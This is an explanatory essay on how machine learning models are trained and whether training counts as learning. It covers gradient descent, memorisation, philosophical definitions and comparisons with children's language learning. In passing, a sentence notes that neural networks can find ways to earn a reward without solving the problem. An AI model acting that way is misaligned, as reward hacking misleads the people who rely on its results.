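# Is machine learning really learning, and what does the name "AI" hide?

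## What happens when a machine is trained?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules that lead from a question to an answer. Engineers choose a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, collect examples of what the function should produce, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs are close to the examples. Spam filters, speech recognisers and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are all made with some version of this procedure. Machine learning is part of a wider field, artificial intelligence (AI), and companies mostly sell machine learning products as AI.

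"Machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" each borrow a word from human life, and whether those words fit depends largely on what the machine does. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means changing the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. A model with a single parameter is enough to show how this works.

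### A model with one parameter

Suppose that an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. These two pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), are the training data. The model is y = wx, a straight line through the origin, and w is its only parameter. For the loss, take the gap between each output and its target, square it, and average the squares (the "mean squared error"):

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

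Training needs a starting value for w, say 0. The model then outputs 0 for both inputs. The gaps are 2 and 4, their squares are 4 and 16, and the loss is 10.

Gradient descent, the standard method of training, uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to move the parameter. Here the slope is 5(w − 2), which is −10 at w = 0. A negative slope means that the loss falls as w rises, so w should go up. How far it goes depends on a step size that the engineer picks in advance. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. The computer then calculates the loss and the slope again at w = 1 and repeats the process.

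| Step | w | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

*Linear regression*, a page of Google's introductory course, describes gradient descent as this loop, repeated until further rounds hardly lower the loss. In the example, each step halves the distance between w and 2, and after ten steps w is about 1.998. With a step size of 0.2, the first step would bring w to 2, but with 0.5 each step would overshoot by more than the one before, and the loss would grow without limit.

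After three steps, only one stored number in the machine has changed, from 0 to 1.75. The formula y = wx, the rule for computing the loss, the step size and the program that ran the loop are the same as before. The model holds no separate record of the two training points, and deleting them would not affect its outputs. Its outputs have changed for the two training inputs and for other inputs too. For an input of 3, it used to output 0 and now outputs 5.25.

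Engineers cannot tell from the training data whether 5.25 is a good prediction, so they keep some examples out of training. If this held-out data contains the pair (3, 6), the model is off by 0.75, and further training would shrink the error towards zero. Doing well on cases outside the training data is called generalisation, and it is what anyone who builds a model for practical use wants. It also depends on choices that the data do not determine. The curve y = 2ˣ passes through (1, 2) and (2, 4) just as exactly as y = 2x does, but it gives 8 for an input of 3. The person who chose the form y = wx ruled that curve out before training began.

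Memorisation means storing training examples so that the model can reproduce them closely or word for word. A table containing the two pairs would have a loss of zero but no answer for 3. Real models can fail in a similar way, which is called overfitting. Google gives the example of a complicated model that separates sick trees from healthy ones very well in its training set but rather badly among new trees.

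### From a line to the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, which limits the vocabulary to four words, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

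To train such a model, a program takes a real text, runs the model on the opening words and looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that comes next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in the chapter *Large Language Models*, the program averages this loss over many positions in the text, and an algorithm named backpropagation computes the slope of the average with respect to every parameter. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a little, as it moved w. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text contains the right answer at every position.

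The function is much larger than y = wx. A large language model is a neural network, in which many layers of multiplications and additions feed into one another. A step between layers keeps them from collapsing into a single straight-line formula. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on its product site in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

Most companies do not publish how a training run of this kind goes, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models in unusual detail. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Its first and longest stage of training took 450,000 steps of gradient descent, each on some 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. The team changed the mix of texts for the last 240,000 of these steps, during which the average loss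 fell from 1.10 over the first hundred steps to 0.98 over the last thousand. This corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the right token from about 0.33 to 0.38. The improvement is small because the model had already trained for 210,000 steps on the earlier mix, and because the next word in a text is often open: several words could follow "thanks for", and no amount of training will make one of them certain.

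The engineers also had to intervene often during the run. Shortly before step 200,000, the loss jumped from roughly 0.9 to 18, and restarting from a copy saved just before the jump mostly led to another one at nearly the same place. The engineers got past that point by going back to a much earlier copy. The K2 Team counted 40 of these longer rollbacks in this stage.

To achieve a low loss when predicting the next token in varied text, a model needs parameters that reflect many kinds of regularities. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can give the right continuations a high probability only if its parameters somehow reflect arithmetic and the history of literature, respectively. It can also come to favour "he" after "The professor said that", because its parameters reflect whatever regularities the text has,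 including ones that people would rather not pass on.

### The stages of training

This first stage is called pretraining, and it uses most of the computing power. The K2 Team took its text from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. About 10 trillion tokens of it were synthetic, meaning that other programs generated them. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as a page of exam questions would.

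Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these are instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before and only the data differ, so after fine-tuning a helpful answer is the probable continuation of a request.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model produces a whole answer, something scores it, and the training program changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two sources of the score, or reward: people's preferences between answers, and automatic checks. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can often establish whether an answer is correct. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its largest model in this way, including one for web search and one for scientific reasoning.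 Each version acted in a test environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then combined the five versions' parameters into a single model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned it to repair the remaining gaps.

In pretraining, the target is always an existing text, so it is fair to describe the model as fitted to what has been written. Reinforcement learning makes this common description out of date, because no target text is needed when the reward comes from checking the result. A solution that appears nowhere in the training data earns the same reward as a familiar one if it passes the check.

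### Patterns or copies?

It is easy to tell generalisation from memorisation with one parameter and two data points, but hard with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. The difference matters for almost everything people say about these models. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's output alone does not show which has occurred. A model may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ because the answer was in its training data, or because its parameters carry out the arithmetic.

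The researchers used compression to separate memorisation from generalisation. Roughly, a model has memorised a text to the extent that someone who has the model can write the text down in fewer bits than the general patterns of the language would allow. They first trained small models on random strings of bits, which have no patterns, so the models could only memorise them. These models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text also memorised until they reached their capacity, but as the researchers added more data beyond that point, the models memorised particular examples less and increasingly generalised instead.

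These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to larger ones is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up around 7 terabytes, about two thousand times as much. Such a model cannot contain a full copy of its training data, even though text compresses well. It can still contain copies of particular passages, which has become an issue in copyright cases.

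Another test compares two models, one trained with a given text and one without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) explains that, under this test, a text counts as memorised only if the model trained without it does badly on it. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers mostly have to use approximations.

Memorisation and generalisation can also vary independently. *Memory Dial* (2026) introduced a training method with a setting that increases the pressure to memorise. Turning it up on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, raised accuracy on test questions that had been part of the training and left it unchanged on questions that had not. A good score on familiar questions is therefore no evidence of generalisation, which is a practical problem because public test questions tend to end up in training data.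 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such contamination among the reasons why test results can overstate what a system does in practice.

A task can be more or less familiar to a model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (January 2026) tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. It found that every model played worse the less its training data was likely to contain about the kind of position on the board. A pure lookup table would not behave this way, and one would not expect a player who had fully grasped the game to do so either.

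### Training and use

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computer runs the model with the parameters set during training. Engineers call this inference. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the input before producing the next, and this normally changes none of the parameters. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even methods that use a lot of extra computation on a hard question usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a model in service as "frozen".

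People who have used a chatbot may be surprised that its parameters stay the same during a conversation, since its later replies take account of what they wrote earlier. This happens because the program feeds the conversation so far back in as part of the input. Examples in the input can improve performance on a task, an effect known as in-context learning, without changing the parameters. To change them, developers ordinarily carry out more training and release a new version. Hou and colleagues survey exceptions, known as "test-time training", that update parameters during use.

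### Machine learning and AI

Some programs called AI were never trained. For decades, much of the field consisted of programs whose rules people wrote by hand. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, substituted words according to fixed patterns. Jurafsky and Martin recall that people still confided in it, and some asked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room. Other programs search through possible sequences of moves and pick the one that leads to the best result. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was mainly a search program. A trained model can also guide a search or be part of a product full of hand-written rules.

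Machine learning is one part of AI, and large language models are one part of machine learning. There is no sharp boundary between machine learning and ordinary statistics. People were fitting lines to points by least squares, a technique now called regression, more than a century before electronic computers, and few would have said that the line had learned something. The K2 Team's largest model was trained by a procedure of the same general kind, and before its final stages of training it already correctly answered 92.5 per cent of the problems in a 2026 American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students.

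Whether repeatedly adjusting numbers to reduce a loss should be called "learning" is a separate question from whether the things this procedure produces should be called "intelligent". Someone could hold that Deep Blue was intelligent though it hardly learned, or that the line y = 1.75x has learned a little but is not intelligent at all.

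## Does a trained machine meet any definition of learning?

Training made the one-parameter model better at its task, both on its training data and on a new case. Whether that counts as learning depends on the definition, and the people who study learning have never agreed on one. Engineers have usually defined it as improvement, psychologists as a change in behaviour, and philosophers of education as gaining knowledge. Trained machines easily satisfy some of these definitions and fail others, but animals and schoolchildren also fail some.

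### Learning as improvement

The phrase "machine learning" comes from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who spent his spare time programming a computer to play checkers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, it first appeared in the title of Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, points out that the paper does not contain the definition many writers credit to it, that the field lets computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". Samuel's own wording was more guarded. He left the philosophical question aside and aimed to make a computer behave in a way that, in people or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning".

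The program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. Samuel tried two ways of improving it. In the first, rote learning, the program stored positions from play with their scores. A stored score might already reflect a search three moves ahead, so when a later three-move search ended at that position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it opened well, and Samuel judged that it played like a rather better-than-average novice, though its middle game had hardly improved.

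The second method, which Samuel called generalisation, is closer to modern training. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, and the program adjusted the weights. One copy, Alpha, played against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during a game. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the features that had raised the earlier score had probably been given too little weight. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After 28 games, the program was approaching what people described as better-than-average play, but it still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

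Samuel gave the program the rules of the game, a list of 38 features to choose from, and the principle that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. He noted that reversing the sign of that last item would have made the program better and better at "give-away" checkers, where players try to lose their pieces.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined learning in 1983 without comparing machines to people or animals. He wrote that learning consists of adaptive changes in a system that let it do the same task, or others of the same kind, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (quoted in Doyle, 1988, *On Rationality and Learning*).

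This definition covers both of Samuel's methods, but also much else. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected that a man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better next time, but nobody would say he learns something whenever he changes the blade. The definition also excludes some learning. Scott tells readers that he was born on a Tuesday, and they have then learned this, though it is hard to imagine a task it would help with. Samuel's program raises a further difficulty, because games against weak opponents made it worse at beating strong ones. It was learning to beat weak players, so whether it had improved depended on the opponent.

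Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition, which Kodelja quotes, resolves some of these difficulties. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the one-parameter model, T is predicting outputs, E is the two training pairs and P is the mean squared error, which fell with every step, so the model has learned by this definition. The razor has not learned, because a new blade is not experience. The definition also lets us say without contradiction that Samuel's program learned with respect to weak opponents and got worse with respect to strong ones.

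Whether a program has learned under Mitchell's definition depends a lot on P, however. A table that just lists the two training pairs has learned perfectly if P is accuracy on those pairs, but has learned nothing if P is accuracy on new inputs. The definition also sets no lower limit on what counts as a task or an improvement. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates programs that only become more efficient from programs whose knowledge changes, and Mitchell's wording covers both. The definition works well for technical use, but people who deny that training is learning seldom deny that the error went down, so it does not really answer them.

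Scott defined learning as "the organization of experience", meaning that the system builds a record of its past dealings with the world that it can itself retrieve and interpret. This definition includes the Tuesday example and excludes the razor. Doyle disliked such definitions because they count all memorising as learning, even memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees, which wastes memory. That waste seems a weak reason to deny that memorising is learning, since people often learn useless things.

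### Learning as changed behaviour

Psychologists who work with animals cannot ask them what they know, so they tend to define learning by what an observer can see. The usual definitions describe learning as a change in behaviour, or in the organism, that results from experience. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors found both versions problematic. In *What is learning?* (2013), they proposed defining learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment, such as food following every press of a lever. They call this "ontogenetic adaptation", meaning adaptation within one individual's life, as opposed to the adaptation of a species by evolution.

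The definition specifies what must cause a change in behaviour, but not what happens inside the organism. A rat that presses the lever less often because it is tired or old has not learned to do so. The same test applies to a model. When y = wx is trained on data in which each target is double the input, w moves towards 2. If the engineers replace the data with (1, 3) and (2, 6) and change nothing else, w moves towards 3. The pattern in the data causes this difference, so a trained model meets every part of the definition except the word "organism".

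De Houwer and Hughes have since removed that word. Their broader definition refers to any "system", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. De Houwer's reason is that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, which makes them hard to compare if learning means storage. This reason is sensible, but it concerns convenience for researchers and is not a discovery about machines. The broader definition also seems to include some immune cells, which respond differently to an infection after earlier infections or vaccinations.

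One might still object that a model does not change itself. A locksmith can file a key and test it in the lock until it works, but the key has learned nothing. On this view, gradient descent is the locksmith and the model is the key. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for the model alone, since engineers normally ship the finished parameters without the program that adjusted them. It is less persuasive for the model and the training program together, because no person decides on each adjustment in that larger system, just as no person decides on each change in a rat's brain.

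### Learning as gaining knowledge

Kodelja reports that philosophers of education have mostly taken learning to mean acquiring knowledge. David Hamlyn denied that conditioning is a form of learning, at least in people, because he held that a change of behaviour is learning only if it comes from knowledge. According to Israel Scheffler, someone who learns that the Earth is round comes to believe it, and comes to know it if it is true and they have adequate evidence. A pupil with a bad textbook can learn something false, and then has a belief but no knowledge.

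Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, apply a similar standard to machines. In their theory, a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it. A right answer reached by luck, such as the correct time on a stopped clock, is not enough.

Few people would readily say that a spam filter believes anything, let alone that it has evidence. Knowledge of facts is only one kind of knowledge, though. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and argued that the second does not reduce to the first. If people had to consult a true proposition before every intelligent act, consulting the right one would itself be an intelligent act that required another proposition, and so on without end. A pianist's skill must therefore consist of something besides facts about playing. Philosophers still dispute how independent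 the two kinds are, as Kodelja notes, but much of what people learn, from walking to pronouncing their own language, looks like the practical kind.

This gives the defenders of "machine learning" some support, since a program that reliably wins at checkers has an ability it did not have before. But Ryle did not count every reliable performance as know-how, and remarked that nobody calls a clock intelligent for keeping good time. A skilled person also notices mistakes, corrects them and copes with new circumstances. Models do these things to varying degrees, and there is a large difference between a spam filter and a large language model.

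### Proof as a condition of "real learning"

Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel set a much higher standard in 2018, and concluded that no existing form of machine learning was real learning. They start from the classroom. In an example that Information Age retells, a pupil comes home and reports having learned the factorial function, n!, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n (so 4! is 24). The parent asks whether the pupil really learned it, and sets a test. As Kodelja gives their conditions, an agent has really learned a function f on the natural numbers only if the agent

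1. understands the formal definition of f,
2. can produce f(x) for every natural number x, and
3. can prove that these values are correct.

They then argue by contradiction. Suppose that a neural network has really learned the factorial function. It was trained on pairs of n and n!, and adjusted to bring its outputs close to n!. Being close on the examples does not guarantee the right value for every n. For instance, the cubic curve that passes exactly through the first four factorials, 1, 2, 6 and 24, gives 67 for the fifth, which should be 120. Even if the network gave the right value for every n, training would not have given it a proof of this. It would therefore fail the third condition, which contradicts the supposition. Bringsjord and the others extend this conclusion to the remaining families of machine learning, including those based on symbols, probabilities and simulated evolution.

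Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Ex Nihilo* that genuine learning must end in knowledge, which they take to be true belief for which the agent can express a cogent justification. They conclude that most of what the field calls learning "is nothing of the sort".

The argument is valid for the kind of network it describes, but other kinds now exist. Asked about factorials, a current language model will state the definition, write a program that works for any n within the computer's memory, and prove by induction that the program is correct. Such models now write research-level proofs that proof-checking software can verify. The second and third conditions therefore no longer rule out trained machines as a class, and the argument depends mostly on the word "understands" in the first. A model can pass tests of understanding such as the parent's, and if understanding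 requires more than that, the conditions do not specify what. Bringsjord could still reply that the model has a proof but does not hold its belief because of it, or that the model has no beliefs at all, but this would be a different argument from the one about missing proofs.

Their remarks on fiction have held up less well. They wrote that learning to be a creative writer means producing stories, learning from the reactions and producing more, and that this was hard to imagine even in the machine learning of tomorrow. Reinforcement learning from people's preferences follows the same loop, and developers now routinely use it on models that write stories, though whether the models understand the stories is a separate question.

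The three conditions also exclude much of the learning that people and animals do. Kodelja observes that Bringsjord and colleagues find no real learning in conditioning, in learning by observation or in several other kinds that psychologists study. A toddler who has learned to walk would fail too, because she cannot prove anything about walking. In their 2018 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues accuse machine learning of trying to "trample ordinary language", but in ordinary language toddlers and dogs learn. The three conditions describe mathematical learning at its best. Bringsjord and colleagues also allow that training a neural network can be viewed as producing knowing-how, which is most of what a moderate defender of the term "machine learning" would want. Anyone who agrees with Ryle that acquiring a skill is a way of learning then has little reason to accept that machines do not learn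 at all.

### Rules, practices and the charge of misnomer

Another argument against the word "learning" draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and does not depend on proofs. In the book, a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way. The examples don't prove the pupil wrong, because any finite number of examples fits many rules, just as the model's two training points fitted a curve as well as a line. On a common reading, 1002 is correct because people share a practice of counting, in which they correct one another and accept correction.

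The argument then continues roughly as follows. Someone who learns to add becomes able to be right or wrong by the standards of such a practice, and for them being right differs from merely seeming right. A model only comes to conform to a rule. The people who chose the data and the loss set the standard of correctness, just as Samuel decided that losing pieces was bad. If he had decided it was good, his program would have become better at losing them just as readily. Engineers can measure a model's error, but nothing is an error for the machine itself.

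This is a serious point about rule-following, but it is less clear that all learning involves following rules. A rat that has learned its way to the food takes no part in a practice of giving and accepting corrections, and an infant begins to learn words before it can take much part in one. Language models complicate matters further, since they and people correct each other in ordinary work. A Wittgensteinian may answer that this only looks like taking part, but would then have to explain what is missing without appealing to a hidden inner process, the sort of explanation Wittgenstein warned against.

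Wittgenstein's philosophy can also be used to defend the term "machine learning". He held that many words have no single feature common to all their uses. Board games, ball games and solitaire are all games because of overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "learning" is such a word. The thesis compares two simple models, one of them a fitted line, with a child learning the names of colours and with people who teach themselves a skill. It finds both similarities and differences, and concludes that the human and machine uses of "learning" belong to one family and that applying the word to a program does not ascribe a mind to it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word is plainly meaningless when applied to software. However, it does not show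 where the family ends, and a generous reader could find some resemblance between learning and almost any lasting change.

Researchers in the learning sciences, the field that studies how people learn in classrooms, workplaces and elsewhere, have called "machine learning" a misnomer for a related reason. In their theories, a learner is an agent who has purposes, takes part in activities with other people, and changes as a person by doing so. They argue that algorithms process data without doing any of this, so using a word for a human activity to describe them misrepresents both the machines and the activity. Padial (2019), in *Técnicas de programación «Deep Learning»*, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that animals are always caught up in their surroundings while people can withdraw into themselves and reflect. Padial considers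 "machine learning" a metaphor because human and animal learning requires either intellect or the forming of habits, and a machine has neither self-awareness nor a body of its own in which to form habits.

The education theorist Stephen Downes replies that people and machines both use experience to develop networks of connections. He adds that common complaints about neural networks, such as needing too much data or finding ways to earn a reward without solving the problem, also describe difficulties in human learning. Researchers can measure how large the differences are. But similar networks would not by themselves supply purposes or a social life, so Downes's reply meets only part of the charge. A more direct answer is that the charge depends on defining learning by the human case, though people said that animals learn long before there were learning sciences. Padial, too, mentions the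 immune system as a possible case of learning without consciousness.

### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five examples: an ordinary thermostat, a spam filter trained on labelled messages, a game-playing program trained by playing against itself, a rat that finds its way through a maze faster each day, and a pupil learning long division. Mitchell wrote only about computer programs, so the table extends his definition to the rat and the pupil.

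| Definition | Thermostat | Spam filter | Self-play program | Rat | Pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel: would pass for learning in people or animals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simon: does better next time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell: improves at a task with experience | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| De Houwer and colleagues: regularities change an organism's behaviour | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
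| The same for any system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains knowledge of how to do something | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Gains knowledge of facts, with reasons | No | No | No | Disputed | Usually |
| Real learning, with understanding and proof | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

The thermostat is a useful comparison because it responds to its surroundings but follows the same rule on its thousandth night as on its first. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) cites a definition of an "adaptive system" as one that responds acceptably, by some criterion, when its environment or its own structure changes, and a thermostat arguably fits this. A thermostat that records when people turn up the heating and adjusts its schedule would meet the same definitions of learning as the trained spam filter, while a spam filter with hand-written rules would fare no differently from the ordinary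 thermostat.

Rats are a difficult case for more than one definition. In experiments from around 1930, rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward ran it almost as well as trained rats soon after food appeared at the end. They had evidently learned the layout before their performance showed it, which is a problem for any definition that equates learning with improved performance. The psychologist Edward Tolman concluded that rats form something like a map. Others explain the behaviour without one, which is the reason for "disputed" in the table.

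A good pupil who divides 157 by 12 and gets 13 with remainder 1 can check the answer by working out that 12 × 13 + 1 = 157, but this justifies only that one answer. Very few pupils, and probably few of their parents, could prove that long division gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. If real learning requires such a proof, most people who use long division have never really learned it.

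### What the disagreement is about

Two people can agree about a training run's data, the changes in the model's parameters and its results on new cases, yet one may say that the model has learned while the other says that only living things learn. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both expect the same results. Nor could an experiment settle whether a definition of learning should require an organism, a proof or a place in a human practice. In Kodelja's terms, "real learning" may mean learning that is not fake or learning of the highest kind, so someone can consistently say that machines learn in the first sense but not in the second.

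Other disagreements sound similar but are about facts. Researchers can investigate whether a model that divides three-digit numbers will also divide ten-digit ones, whether it can give reasons that hold up, and whether those reasons have anything to do with how it reached the answer. Disagreements about whether it has beliefs or understands a definition are harder to classify, because people disagree both about what happens in the model and about what would count as belief or understanding.

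Kodelja concluded that machine learning is learning, but only at the level of animals and the lower forms of human learning. That was a reasonable summary in 2019, but it assumes that learners can be ranked on a single scale, and a language model fits badly on any such scale. It can write a proof that very few people could, but its parameters normally stay the same however long it is used, whereas a rat's brain changes with experience.

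The choice of word still matters because "learned" suggests more than it strictly means. People who hear that a pupil has learned long division will expect the pupil to use it to split a bill, and to notice that 157 divided by 12 cannot be 130. They may well expect the same of a model that is said to have learned long division, and testing a particular model can show whether it meets that expectation.

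## How does training compare with the way people learn?

Researchers can compare people and models without agreeing on a definition of learning, by looking at how much experience each needs and what each can do with it afterwards. Language is the easiest kind of experience to count, and models get far more of it than any person.

### Words and tokens

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month. Children in surroundings with little talk hear about 100,000. By age five, a child has therefore heard roughly 6 to 60 million words, and a 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have reached 400 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a similar figure, 350 million words, for the average person of college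 age.

The Decoder reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, one of its 2026 models, on 33 trillion tokens. That is roughly 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word, the nominal rate in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

| Person | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's training text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | about 4,200,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of talk | 60 million | about 420,000 |
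| 20-year-old who hears little talk and does not read | 30 million | about 850,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot of talk and reads a lot | 400 million | about 63,000 |

Estimates for children differ by a factor of ten, so these ratios can be trusted only to about an order of magnitude. The comparison is also uneven, because V4-Pro's training text covers many languages and a great many scientific papers, and some of that text presumably contributed to abilities that no five-year-old has. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match a child at what the child can do.

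Children also get much that no transcript contains. They see and touch the things people talk about, they act and find out what happens, and adults answer them and point at things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that children take in as much data through sight alone as language models get from text. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, about as much as 33 trillion tokens at three or four bytes each. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn from them. Children born blind also learn to talk without trillions of words, so sight cannot fully explain how children learn language from so few.

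### A human amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a person hears. Entrants train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers want training methods that need less text, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that they also have a scientific aim, because experiments on a model are more likely to apply to people if its circumstances resemble a person's. Researchers could run experiments on a model that they could not run on a child, such as removing every relative clause from its training text and then testing it on relative clauses.

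Models trained on small amounts of text have done surprisingly well. On the contest's own tests, the winning entries in the first edition outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests involve choosing which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical. The 2025 edition ranked systems separately by their scores on language tasks and by their likeness to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a "masked" language model had the best task scores in the 10-million-word track. Such a model learns by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, and this one's training program changed which words it hid as training progressed. For the 2026 edition, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues kept both limits and announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

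However, the contest's training conditions differ from a child's. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first edition was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. The rules also allow ten passes through the same 100 million words, and no child hears that much repetition. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises the deeper objection that, with so little data, the result depends mostly on the model's design. A good score therefore reveals little about people unless there is independent reason to think they share that design.

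In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech that children had heard, taken from videos that twenty English-speaking families recorded from their children's point of view. On a test of grammar where guessing gives 50 per cent, GPT-2 Small scored 55 per cent on average when trained on one family's transcripts and 67 per cent when trained on all twenty. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at 50 per cent throughout. The transcripts totalled about 2.8 million tokens, which a talkative household produces in two or three months, so the experiment cannot show what a whole childhood of transcripts would yield. The results suggest that grammar is easier to learn from a small amount of talk than basic knowledge about the world is.

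The course of learning differs too. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed reports by the parents of 1,841 children about which words their children said. In Frank's statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of the child's age:

odds ∝ (age)^κ

If κ is 1, every month of experience counts as much as the one before, and doubling the age doubles the odds. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may need only a few encounters with "ibex". Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard, and found values of κ around 1.

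This is good evidence that children do something that standard pretraining does not, but it doesn't show what that is. Older children process speech faster, remember more and use the words they know to work out new ones. They also get better at pronouncing words, which increases the number of words they say without any change in how they learn. The comparison leaves out in-context learning, through which a large model can use a new word correctly after a single definition in its input. As Frank notes, though, that ability typically emerges only with vastly more text than children receive.

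### One child's camera

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained a model on pictures as well as words. Both came from a head camera that a child known as Sam wore for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 per cent of Sam's waking life in that time, and extracted about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

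One part of their model turned a frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they did not. Nobody told the program which word in "look at the ball" went with which object, but over many moments, "ball" occurred with balls more often than with anything else.

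The model received a word and four frames and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was correct 62 per cent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing gives 25 per cent. When the researchers trained it on shuffled frames and utterances, its accuracy fell nearly to chance. With the original training, it also scored about 35 per cent on pictures of objects against a white background, which looked quite unlike the scenes in Sam's home.

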